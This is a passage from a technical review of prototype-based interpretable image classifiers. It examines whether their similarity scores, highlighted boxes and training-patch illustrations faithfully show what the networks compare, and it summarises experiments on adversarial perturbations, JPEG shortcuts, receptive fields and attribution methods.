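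With an encoder trained on images of the digestive tract, the method separated normal from abnormal pictures almost as well as ordinary classifiers using the same encodings. The explanation is built in because the similarities determine the answer, even though no one trained the encoder to work with prototypes. But it explains only the new classifier, whose answers can differ from those of any classifier already in use. Premise 2 also depends on how the patches are clustered. The paper describes the method as using K-medoids, which makes each centre a real patch, but describes the experiments as using k-means, whose centres are averages and need not match any real patch.

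## Whether the network's similarity is one a person can see

A ProtoPNet explanation shows two patches side by side with a similarity score. It convinces a reader only if the patches look alike to the reader (premise 3). In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues restate this premise as a testable condition that ProtoPNet scores two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person.

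The condition has two parts. The first is that a high score guarantees a visible likeness, which would let readers trust the pairs of pictures in an explanation. The second is that a visible likeness guarantees a high score, which would also let them predict how the network will treat a new photograph. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that both must hold, because "this looks like that" means something between two people only when they find things similar for the same reasons. The condition is weaker than that, since a network's scores could match a person's judgments on every pair of patches for different reasons. A single counterexample refutes the condition, but in practice it matters more how common the exceptions are.

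### A head on the stomach

To test whether a high score guarantees a visible likeness, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on the bird photographs with three encoders: ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19. They took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched a sensible place in it, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. A program then searched for changes to the pixels that would maximise

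$$\text{average similarity at the stomach} - \text{average similarity at the head}.$$

No pixel value could change by more than 8 of its 255 levels, or about 3 per cent, which is too little for people to notice. The program took 40 small steps and altered only the regions that mattered for the two scores. Attackers use the same technique to make a network misclassify an image, but the program used it to change the explanation.

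In the published examples, the head prototype then matched the stomach with a score that Hoffmann and colleagues call remarkably high. They regard any score above 4 as very high, and the sparrow's head in Chen and colleagues' example scored 3.954. The network still classified every altered photograph correctly, so a person could not tell from the picture or the predicted species that the explanation had changed.

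To measure how easy such failures are to produce, Hoffmann and colleagues attacked 200 correctly classified test photographs. They tried each photograph's five best-matching prototypes in turn and counted a success if at least one came to match some other place better than its original one. The attack succeeded on 99.5 per cent of the photographs with ResNet-18 and on 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34. This criterion is generous because the attack also lowers the score at the original place, so the new match need not be strong.

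Someone who wants to move an explanation can therefore nearly always do so. But deliberately constructed changes are weak evidence of how often an ordinary photograph produces a senseless match. People's ratings of similarity are more direct evidence, and Elhadri and colleagues report that these clearly differ from the networks' scores. This vulnerability to deliberate changes is also not specific to prototypes, since the prototype layer inherits it from the encoder beneath it. When Hoffmann and colleagues aimed changes of the same size at the predicted species instead, the accuracy of both ResNet networks fell to zero.

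The standard defence is adversarial training, which adds altered pictures of this kind to the training data. It cut the attack's success rate to 34 per cent with ResNet-18 and 27 per cent with ResNet-34. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent with ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent with ResNet-34, and few users would accept a loss of about 20 points.

### Compression as a clue

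The other experiment, which involves no attacker, tests whether a visible likeness guarantees a high score. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, and it leaves faint traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and heavily compressed their training photographs. Such a difference between classes could arise by accident if their pictures came from different sources. The researchers then took compressed test photographs that the network classified correctly, noted the score of the best-matching prototype, and gave the network the uncompressed originals.

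In the examples they show, the score dropped sharply although the two versions look almost identical. The scores did not simply shrink in proportion, either. The prototypes that matched best in one version were generally not the ones that matched best in the other. There is one such example per encoder, and the further ones in the appendix are cases in which the experiment succeeded, so they can't establish a typical drop. The accuracy figures cover the whole test set and are better evidence. They are in per cent:

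| Encoder | Ordinary training, original test photographs | Half the species compressed in training and testing | The same network, original test photographs | Random compression in training, original test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75 | 80.19 | 44.75 | 76.32 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58 | 82.14 | 46.12 | 77.70 |
| VGG-19 | 76.39 | 81.08 | 49.60 | 76.30 |

Compressing the photographs of half the species raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, presumably because the network could use the traces of compression to rule out half the species. When the test photographs lacked these traces, accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points. Photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so the whole loss came from the species with compressed training pictures. If each half has about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on those species dropped by 63 to 72 points.

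None of this is visible in the explanation, which shows one wing beside another and gives a reader no reason to think of file formats. Prototypes can expose a misleading clue when the clue is visible. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net for skin lesions with a prototype that showed coloured patches found only in pictures of benign lesions. A doctor would spot these patches immediately. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, where scanners leave their own kinds of noise and people are worse at noticing a flawed explanation than they are with birds.

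One remedy is to compress each training picture with a probability of one half, whatever its species. The scores then changed much less when the compression was removed, though the problem did not disappear entirely. Hoffmann and colleagues mention that both of their remedies reduce accuracy, but here any loss was small. On original photographs, the accuracy of networks trained this way was within 2 points of that of networks with ordinary training, and with ResNet-18 it was slightly higher. The remedy requires someone to suspect compression beforehand.

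### Random changes and chosen ones

Some newer papers report how stable prototypes are under random noise, which is a much easier test to pass than Hoffmann and colleagues' attack. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a colour photograph, with all the weights equal in size. If every value changes by the same small amount in the direction that raises the score, the effects add up. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the score is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388. Real encoders behave much like a weighted sum when the changes are very small.

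Carretero and colleagues measured stability, which is whether a prototype stays with the same annotated part of a bird when they add random noise. PIP-Net did best, and they think this may be because of how it trains its prototypes. Their design, OPAL, does well on stability and on consistency, the tendency of a prototype to match the same part in different photographs. The version of OPAL that averages over the whole grid was about as accurate but did much worse on both measures, so comparing parts seems to matter more for OPAL's explanations than for its predictions.

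The encoder also affects how much prototype activations change when the picture is altered. For ProtoQuant, Janusz and colleagues measured a change of 0.07 with DeiT-Small and 6.80 with ConvNeXt-Tiny. They attribute the difference to attention, which lets DeiT-Small combine information from the whole picture at every position.

The most detailed recent figures for deliberately chosen changes come from sound recordings. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) attacked AudioProtoPNet, a prototype network for recordings, by pushing a recording's encoding towards a randomly chosen prototype. The study's stability score combines how well the classification survives with how little the encoding moves. At one strength of attack, the score was 0.27 after ordinary training, and 0.37 and 0.65 after two kinds of adversarial training.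 At twice that strength, the scores were 0.12, 0.27 and 0.57, so the better method's lead over ordinary training grew from 0.38 to 0.45. As the title says, adversarial training also helped with recordings unlike the training data. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) studies another general technique, which limits how fast a network's output can change with its input.

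### A zero that counts for the other digits

Even when the network and a person agree about what a prototype resembles, the person can misjudge what the prototype does. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) built on Li and colleagues' network for handwritten digits. Their task was to separate the digit 0 from all the others, and they ask whether a 1, the label for any other digit, can look like a 0.

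García-Cuesta and colleagues trained a network with four successive layers of prototypes. They then copied the four prototypes of the deepest layer into a network with a single prototype layer and trained the rest of that network around them. This second network classified 99.83 per cent of the digits correctly. One of its prototypes decodes to a clear 0, and the twelve test images nearest to it are all well-formed zeros. But when the researchers converted that prototype's two weights into percentages, 66 per cent went to the class "others".

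The similarity here matches what a person sees, but the weight is misleading. A share of 66 per cent means that the weight for "others" is about 0.66 lower than the weight for 0. The layer multiplies weights by distances, so the farther an image is from this prototype, the more its score for "others" falls relative to its score for 0. This means that looking less like a zero makes the network favour classifying the image as 0.

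A network can include such a prototype and still be accurate, because the other prototypes outweigh it. Suppose the encoder places zeros at 0 on a line and other digits at 3, with prototypes at −1, 0 and 3. Let the lead of the class 0 over "others" be

$$-2(z+1)^2 + z^2 + (z-3)^2 = 7 - 10z.$$

The lead is 7 for a zero and −23 for another digit, so the network classifies both correctly. But the middle term rises with distance from the prototype at 0, which sits exactly on the zeros. Someone who looked only at that prototype would think that being close to it counts towards a zero, when it actually counts against one.

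The finding therefore undermines the claim in premise 1 that people can read the sum. Li and colleagues' network had a milder version of this problem, a prototype that looks like a 2 but has stronger weights for 7 and 8. ProtoPNet is less prone to it because it assigns each prototype to a class and initially gives it a positive weight for that class.

García-Cuesta and colleagues also froze random prototypes and trained the rest of the network on all ten digits. Accuracy was comparable, and the prototypes still decoded to sharp digits. A prototype's numbers evidently mean little by themselves, because the encoder and decoder can be trained to fit almost any set of points. *Birds look like cars* presents an extreme case of this flexibility, a bird classifier whose prototypes are cars.

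### Colour, shape or texture

Even when two patches look alike to everyone, it can be unclear which feature the network compared. If both show an orange beak, the score may depend on the colour, the outline or the texture. Elhadri and colleagues list this ambiguity among the unsolved problems of part prototypes. Showing several patches for each prototype helps a little, but the reader still has to guess what they have in common.

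Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, find out by experiment. A program alters one property of a photograph and measures how far the similarity score falls:

- For hue, it shifts every colour.
- For saturation, it blends the picture with a grey copy.
- For contrast, it blends the picture with a uniform grey.
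- For shape, it bends the picture along a wave.
- For texture, it smooths away fine detail.

If $g$ is the original score and $\hat g$ the score at the same place after the change, the importance of the property for that photograph is $g - \hat g$. The property's importance for the prototype in general is the average of these differences over all training photographs, weighted by $g$ so that photographs that don't contain the prototype don't dilute the result. Suppose a hue shift lowers the score from 4 to 2 in one photograph and from 0.5 to 0.4 in another. The plain average of the two drops is 1.05, but the weighted average is (4 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 4.5, or about 1.79.

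They applied this to the 2,000 prototypes of a ProtoPNet with 78.3 per cent accuracy. One prototype shows red webbed feet, and a person might take it to stand for webbing. Its score depended mainly on hue and hardly on shape, and its best matches from other species had red feet. Another shows a red eye, but its score depended little on hue, and its best matches had dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican look much the same, but the score of one depended mostly on shape and contrast, one on texture and two on hue.

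These tests intervene on the network itself, so the results describe what it computed. But smoothing away texture can also soften outlines. Nauta and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the five changes until each moved the encodings by the same average distance. This makes the changes comparable for a single prototype, but it means the results can't show which property the network relies on most overall. If a network largely ignored hue, they would have used a larger shift in hue to reach the same distance. They also take very small p-values as confirmation that the scores from training and test photographs do not differ, although small p-values normally indicate that they do.

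### A separate branch for colour

Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, object that a statement such as "colour is important" leaves open which colour. Their network separates colour from shape and texture before it compares anything. One branch receives a grey version of the photograph, so it can use only shape and texture. The other receives a colour copy shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels and processes each pixel separately, so it can use almost nothing but colour.

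Each branch computes a score between 0 and 1 for every position and every prototype. The network multiplies the two scores at each position, takes the highest product for each prototype, and averages these over the prototypes of a class. Because it multiplies before it takes the maximum, a prototype scores high only if the right shape and colour occur in the same place. In an example from Pach and colleagues, a lazuli bunting scores 0.90, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.72 on four parts, which average 0.86. The 0.72 is the product of 0.8 for shape and texture and 0.9 for colour. Training also uses outlines of parts from a separate network, so that a given prototype number stands for the same part, such as the head, in every species.

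To test the separation, they changed the hue of the bird photographs but kept the brightness that people perceive. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Network | Original colours | Changed hue |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9 | 53.0 |
| LucidPPN | 81.9 | 71.7 |
| LucidPPN's grey branch alone | 80.3 | 80.3 |

Wrong colours do not affect the grey branch, by design. Colour adds less than 2 points to LucidPPN's accuracy on normal photographs, but wrong colours lower it by 10. The drop is large because the network multiplies the colour and shape scores, so a colour score of 0.1 reduces even a shape score of 0.9 to 0.09. The colour branch did not improve accuracy on cars, which come in many colours.

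Pach and colleagues also recruited 60 online workers, 30 for each network. They showed the workers the prototypes of the two most probable species, without the scores, and asked which species the network had chosen. The workers were right 67.9 per cent of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0 per cent with PIP-Net; guessing would give 50 per cent. The difference is only just significant (one-sided p = 0.044). LucidPPN's display also marks each part on a drawing of a bird, so colour may not explain all of the difference. The main limitation, according to Pach and colleagues, is that the grey branch still mixes shape and texture.

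### Two views of one patch

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) changes the training objective. It attributes the mismatch with human judgement to the assumption that pictures of one class should share prototypes. In its example, a class consists of every drawing with a sun or a dog, and a network that pulls pictures of the class towards a common prototype may use the same one for suns and dogs. ProtoPNet's cluster cost has this weakness because it draws one patch of every photograph towards a prototype of the photograph's class, whatever the patch shows.

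In PIP-Net, the encoder's output at each position is a list of shares that add up to 1, with one share per prototype. Training starts without labels. A program makes two altered views of a photograph, choosing changes after which a person would still call the views similar. If $z'$ and $z''$ are the lists for the same patch in the two views, the alignment loss is the average over all patches of

$$-\log(z' \cdot z'').$$

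With three prototypes, the lists (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0) have a product of 0.74 and a loss of 0.30. If both lists are (0.5, 0.5, 0), the loss is 0.69 even though the lists are identical. The loss reaches zero only if both views assign the patch entirely to the same prototype, so it rewards clear assignments as well as matching ones.

Assigning every patch in every picture to a single prototype would also bring the loss to zero. A second loss prevents this by penalising any prototype that hardly appears in a batch of training pictures. It treats prototypes that appear a few times almost the same as those that appear many times, because sky is naturally more common than beaks. After ten passes through the data, training adds the species labels and continues with all the losses together.

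The alignment loss directly supports only half of Hoffmann and colleagues' condition, namely that patches which look alike to a person should match for the network. The loss does not penalize assigning suns and dogs to the same prototype, as long as the network does so in both views. The pressure to use every prototype makes this less likely, but whether it happens has to be measured.

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues therefore measured purity. For each prototype they took the ten bird photographs with the highest scores and checked how often the matched patch contained the centre of the same annotated part. The averages on test photographs were:

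| Network | Encoder | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.36 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net before training with labels | ResNet | 0.29 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net before training with labels | ConvNeXt | 0.60 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

Much of PIP-Net's purity of 0.93 comes from the encoder. With a ResNet, its lead over ProtoPNet is 0.19, and changing to ConvNeXt adds another 0.28. When PIP-Net uses a ResNet and is trained only without labels, its purity is lower than ProtoPNet's. Adding labels raises purity by about a third of the scale with both encoders, perhaps because labels lead the network to drop prototypes for leaves and sky.

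Purity also measures how consistently a prototype's patches show the same part, which is not quite the same as how much they look alike. A prototype that matches the heads of red, blue and striped birds can have a purity of 1, even though its patches look quite different. A prototype that matches anything bright blue has low purity, but a person would immediately see what its patches share.

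## Which region of the image was compared

Anyone who uses purity scores or the boxes in an explanation assumes that the highlighted region is the region the network compared with the prototype (premise 4). But the network compares only lists of numbers, so a separate procedure has to determine which pixels each list describes.

### Drawing the box

Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 activation map to the size of the photograph, interpolating smoothly between the 49 scores. They keep the pixels at or above the 95th percentile, about 2,500 out of 50,176, and draw the smallest rectangle that contains them all. They mark a prototype in its own training photograph the same way.

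If those pixels form one compact group, the box is about 50 pixels wide. If two distant latent patches have nearly equal scores, the pixels form two groups and the box also covers the area between them, although the prediction uses only one of the two patches. The smooth heat map looks more precise than it is, because all its values come from 49 numbers.

ProtoTree, a 2021 design, passes a photograph through a decision tree of prototypes. It avoids the problem of two groups by setting every score except the highest to zero before enlarging the map.

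### What a latent patch depends on

Both methods assume that a latent patch describes the square at the same position in the photograph. The patch's receptive field, the set of pixels that can influence it, is usually much larger. In VGG-19, each filter combines 3 by 3 neighbouring positions, which widens the field by two positions. After each block of filters, a pooling layer merges 2 by 2 positions into one. This doubles the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions, so each later filter widens the field by twice as many pixels.

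| Block of VGG-19 | Filters in a row | Pixels between neighbouring positions | Width of the field after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 52 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 124 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 268 |

The photograph is 224 pixels wide, so the receptive field of the central latent patch covers all of it. The edges of the photograph cut the field of a corner patch to 150 by 150 pixels, or 45 per cent of the area. The field covers 70 per cent of the photograph on average over the 49 positions.

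Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, base their objection on this average. It is 100 per cent in most encoders that earlier part-prototype networks used. Carmichael and colleagues give VGG-19's 70 per cent as the lowest, but their own figure for VGG-16, which Chen and colleagues also used, is 52.5 per cent. They argue that if every latent patch depends on most or all of the photograph, a box enclosing 5 per cent of it misrepresents what the network compared. ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive fields but never uses them, as Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*.

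However, a receptive field includes every pixel that can influence a latent patch, even slightly. A field of 100 per cent therefore shows only that the design allows the whole photograph to matter.

### Moving the box without changing the answer

Carmichael and colleagues also question where the box is placed. Suppose a prototype best matches the latent patch in the top right corner of the grid, and a step added after the encoder transposes the grid, swapping its rows and columns. The scores and predictions stay the same, because the 49 latent patches are unchanged and the network takes the highest score wherever it occurs. But the box moves to the bottom left corner of the photograph. A score's position in the grid therefore shows where the information came from only if the encoder keeps positions in order.

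Ordinary convolutional layers can break this order too. In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) construct a network with two layers whose filters copy the value from the upper left neighbour. The second layer also skips every other position, so a 3 by 3 picture becomes a 2 by 2 grid. If only the top left pixel is lit, the first layer moves the signal to the centre, and the second moves it to the bottom right cell. The enlarged map then highlights the bottom right of the picture, which did not influence that cell.

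Real bird classifiers are not trained with such filters. In standard encoders, the receptive field of a latent patch is centred on the patch's own square, apart from edge effects, but training determines which pixels within the field matter most. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how inaccurate the boxes are in practice.

### Changing the pixels outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test whether pixels outside the box affect the match. For each bird photograph in the test set, they take the prototype with the highest score and draw its box. A program then makes 40 small adjustments to the pixels outside the box, chosen to lower that score. If the network compared only the pixels in the box, the score would not change.

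They measure how far the box moves on a scale from 0 per cent, if the old and new boxes coincide, to 100 per cent, if they do not overlap. They also record how much the score falls and how many prototypes of other species overtake the original one. The table includes two remedies for ProtoPNet. All the networks use a ResNet-34 encoder.

| Network | Box movement (%) | Fall in score (%) | Prototypes that overtake | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
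|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, masked training | 16.7 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| ProtoPNet, masked training and alignment loss | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |

ProtoPNet's score falls by about a quarter, so pixels outside the box clearly affect it. Because the score is logarithmic, the distance changes by a larger proportion. If a score of 4 falls by 23.7 per cent, the squared distance to the prototype grows to about 2.7 times its previous value.

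However, three quarters of the score remains after deliberate changes to most of the photograph, which would be surprising if the match depended equally on every part of the image. The test is lenient in that Sacha and colleagues draw the box around the top 10 per cent of pixels instead of the top 5, but harsh in that the program searches for the most damaging changes and may alter each pixel more than the attack of Hoffmann and colleagues allowed.

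Masked training covers random rectangles in half of the training photographs with grey or noise. It greatly reduced the influence of outside pixels and raised ProtoPNet's accuracy by 2.2 points. The alignment loss penalises any difference between the activation map of the whole photograph and that of a copy showing only the highlighted pixels. It makes training take about 40 per cent longer. Together, the two remedies lowered ProtoPool's box movement only from 31.8 to 30.0 per cent.

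### Tracing a score back to pixels

Another approach leaves the trained network alone and looks for a better way to find the pixels behind a score. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) proposes prototypical relevance propagation, or PRP, which starts with the similarity score and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the pixels. The simplest rule of this kind divides a unit's share of the score in proportion to how much each input contributed to the unit's value. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a value of 4, the first receives three quarters of that share and the second receives one quarter. PRP adds a special rule for the layer that computes the similarity.

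Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, compared PRP with the enlarged map and with SmoothGrads, which averages the score's sensitivity to each pixel over ten noisy copies of the photograph. They blackened the pixels that each method ranked highest, up to 2 per cent of the photograph, and measured what share of the score remained at the original position. The lower the share, the better the method had found the pixels that mattered. These are the average shares for test photographs:

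| Network and encoder | Photographs | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | Cropped birds | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Uncropped birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

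The enlarged map is nearly as good as the alternatives for ProtoPNet on cropped bird photos, perhaps because the bird fills so much of the picture that almost any box would land on it. With ProtoTree on uncropped photos, the map is barely better than random pixels.

A misplaced box can make a sound network look faulty. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a highlighted region as background if less than 5 per cent of it lay on the bird. With the enlarged map, 35.4 per cent of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9 per cent of its matches in test photographs were background. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5 per cent, which left only one background prototype. Anyone who trusted the original boxes would have concluded that the network recognises birds by branches and sky. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 on cropped images of birds, the share of matches in the background fell only from 8.8 to 8.0 per cent.

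The same tests also suggest how much of the photograph a match depends on. Xu-Darme and colleagues blackened the pixels that PRP ranked highest and measured the scores of ProtoPNet's prototypes in the training photographs they came from. With a ResNet-50 encoder, the scores fell below a fifth of their original value before 2 per cent of the pixels were blackened. With VGG-19 this took about 7 per cent, although VGG-19 has the smaller receptive field, so the size of the field is evidently a poor guide to how concentrated the important pixels are. But blackening a few pixels can sharply lower a score even if the rest of the photograph also contributes, so this result is compatible with the influence that Sacha and colleagues found outside the box.

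### Maps that cover most of the picture

Wolf and colleagues want a map whose values add up exactly to the quantity it explains and are zero for pixels that have no effect. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, meet both conditions, while enlarged activation maps meet neither. A pixel's Shapley value is the change it causes when pixels are added to a blank image one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

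Suppose an image has two pixels, and its distance to a prototype is 8 when the image is blank, 5 with only pixel A, 6 with only pixel B, and 0 with both. Adding A first lowers the distance by 3, and adding it second lowers it by 6, so A's value is the average change, −4.5. B's value is −3.5, and the two values add up to the total change of −8. A photograph has too many possible orders to try them all, so Wolf and colleagues use an approximation. They also remove the logarithm from ProtoPNet.

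They removed the highest-ranked pixels from the prototypes' own training photographs and measured how much the distance to the prototype grew. In every experiment, the distance grew more than a thousand times as much with the Shapley ranking as with the enlarged map. Xu-Darme and colleagues found much smaller differences in a similar test of ProtoPNet. The logarithm in the score may explain part of the disagreement, because it makes the score very sensitive to small distances. When the squared distance rises from 0 to only about 0.03, a prototype's score in its own photograph drops from 9.21 to 39 per cent of that.

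Wolf and colleagues also trained ProtoPNet to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Almost all the boxes for its prototypes lay in the background, where a doctor could learn nothing from them. The Shapley maps marked parts of the lungs, but also the heart and spine. In images of birds and dogs, the maps included large areas of background. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prototypes draw on most of the image, but concede that their maps are harder to interpret than a box.

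### A wrong picture or a mixed prototype

ProtoTree's boxes fall on the background mostly because of how they are drawn, which doesn't affect the scores or predictions. PRP removes nearly all of the apparent problem without retraining. It is only modestly slower than SmoothGrads, taking about 1.4 times as long per map, though the published program works only with ResNet encoders. But a PRP map is a post-hoc explanation of a built-in score, which weakens Chen and colleagues' claim that nothing in their explanations is post-hoc.

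Redrawing does not help when pixels outside the region change the score. The prototype then encodes, say, a wing together with some of its surroundings, and an accurate picture has to include those surroundings. Projection makes the prototype equal to a latent patch, which is not the encoding of the small crop that a reader sees, so premise 2 is true of the patch but not of the crop. Correcting this fault in the prototype means changing the encoder or its training.

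### Restricting the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues designed PixPNet to take its latent patches from an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller. Its box is exactly the receptive field of the best-matching patch, so no pixel outside the box can affect that patch. To test this way of locating a match, the researchers started from random noise and restored the original pixels one at a time, beginning with those ranked highest. The last two columns give the share of pixels they had to restore to recover the original score.

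| Encoder and last layer used | Average field (% of photograph) | Accuracy on uncropped birds (%) | Pixels restored, receptive fields (%) | Pixels restored, enlarged map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling | 9.7 | 75.3 | 13.0 | 84.1 |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling | 15.7 | 76.4 | 7.0 | 35.5 |
| VGG-19, fourth pooling | 22.8 | 77.1 | 21.4 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling | 52.5 | 79.8 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
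| VGG-19, fifth pooling | 70.4 | 80.1 | 43.4 | 92.9 |

The two rows for VGG-19 give the clearest estimate of how much accuracy is lost with a smaller field. Removing the network's last block reduces the average field from 70.4 to 22.8 per cent of the photograph and lowers accuracy by 3 points. Even the network with the smallest field in the table is about as accurate as the original ProtoPNets on uncropped photographs, though PixPNet also changes the similarity formula and other details.

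PRP's results in this test varied with the encoder. With ResNet-18 it needed 25.4 per cent of the pixels, compared with 96.8 per cent for the enlarged map, but with ResNet-50 it needed all of them, compared with 97.8 per cent. These mixed results conflict with PRP's good results when Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted pixels. A random-noise background is also very unlike anything in the network's training data, so neither test establishes which method is better.

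Some versions of PixPNet do not locate parts of objects, although Carmichael and colleagues describe it as the only network of its kind that truly does. The most accurate version (81.8 per cent) has an average receptive field of 100 per cent, so its boxes are correct but enclose the whole image. With VGG-13, the largest box is 76 by 76 pixels, about a third of the photograph's width and height, and can reasonably stand for a part.

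### Encoding each part alone

In a vision transformer, the receptive field cannot be kept small by stopping early. This kind of network cuts the photograph into patches and uses attention to let each one draw on all the others, from the first layer onwards. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much prototype networks with such encoders rely on this mixing. They encoded each highlighted region with all other patches removed, and then retrained the last layers under the same restriction. Accuracy on birds, in per cent, was:

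| Network | Whole photograph | Regions encoded alone | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |

The middle column exaggerates the problem, because none of these networks had been trained on isolated regions. After retraining on them, PDiscoFormer recovered almost all of its accuracy. The other three networks did not, so their highlighted regions seem to lack much of the information behind their predictions. ProtoViT's regions are also very small, covering 16 per cent of the photograph on average. With the larger parts that Tomczyk and colleagues use in their own network, its accuracy reached 44.8 per cent after retraining.

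They also replaced each region with a uniform colour. ProtoPNet still assigned the blank region 83.7 per cent of its original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the photograph. This dependence on the rest of the photograph is much stronger than Sacha and colleagues found with a convolutional encoder, which fits the way attention works, but the two tests are too different to compare directly.

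Tomczyk and colleagues propose IsoPartFormer, a network that divides the object into up to six parts and encodes each one separately. It also encodes the parts in pairs, because some species differ in how two parts go together. The score for a class is the sum of one term for each part and one for each pair, and changing the pixels of one part does not change the encodings of the other parts. When the researchers removed parts from photographs, the effects closely matched the contributions calculated by the network (a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.17 for ProtoPNet). However, the division into parts still depends on the whole photograph, and so does each part's weight, which is its share of the object's area.

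Separate encoding lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars, compared with the same network using full attention. On birds, the larger of two versions scored 91.9 per cent, compared with 92.6 with full attention and 92.1 for an ordinary classifier with the same encoder. IsoPartFormer also omits projection, and illustrates each part with the most similar parts from training photographs of the predicted class.

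## Whether a training example fixes what a prototype means

Even a perfectly placed box shows only one example of what a prototype matches. Projection makes the prototype equal to the encoding of one patch in one training photograph (premise 2), so a reader knows one input that gets the highest possible score. The reader can't tell from the picture which other patches score nearly as high, but the prototype's contribution when the network classifies a new photograph depends on which patches those are.

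### One patch, several concepts

If the training patch shows a red wing, the prototype might respond to anything red, to wings of any colour, or to the texture of feathers. The patch is consistent with all three.

A toy example with two encoders shows why projection can't settle the matter. Both encoders rate how red a patch is and how much it resembles a wing, from 0 to 1. Encoder A outputs the full redness rating and a tenth of the wing rating. Encoder B outputs a tenth of the redness rating and the full wing rating. In each network, the prototype is the encoding of the same red wing, which rates 1 for both features. With ProtoPNet's similarity formula, two new patches get these scores:

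| New patch | Redness | Wing | Score with encoder A | Score with encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red foot | 1 | 0 | 4.61 | 0.69 |
| Brown wing | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 4.61 |

Two networks could illustrate a prototype with the same image of a red wing, even if the prototype stands for red in one network and for wings in the other. A reader couldn't tell from the image which one it stands for. This ambiguity also occurs in trained networks. For example, one prototype that Nauta, Jutte and colleagues examined shows red webbed feet but responds mainly to hue.

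A prototype stands for a concept only if it responds to the same feature in different photographs, if it still does so after insignificant changes to a photograph, and if people can recognise the feature. These conditions all concern the prototype's response to other pictures, so its own training patch can't establish any of them.

### Recognising birds by parts of cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek tested how much a bird classifier depends on having pictures of birds as prototypes. They used ProtoViT, a 2024 network with a vision transformer encoder. Each of its 2,000 prototypes consists of up to four small patches. The similarity score is the sum of the patches' cosine similarities, so it ranges from −4 to 4 for a prototype with four patches.

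They first trained the network on bird photographs in the normal way. Then they replaced every prototype with the nearest encoding they could find in Stanford Cars, the collection of car photographs, and refitted the last layer. They also repeated the experiment with 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species that do not occur in the training data. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary bird photographs, in per cent, averaged over five runs:

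| Encoder | Prototypes from the training birds | Prototypes from unseen bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

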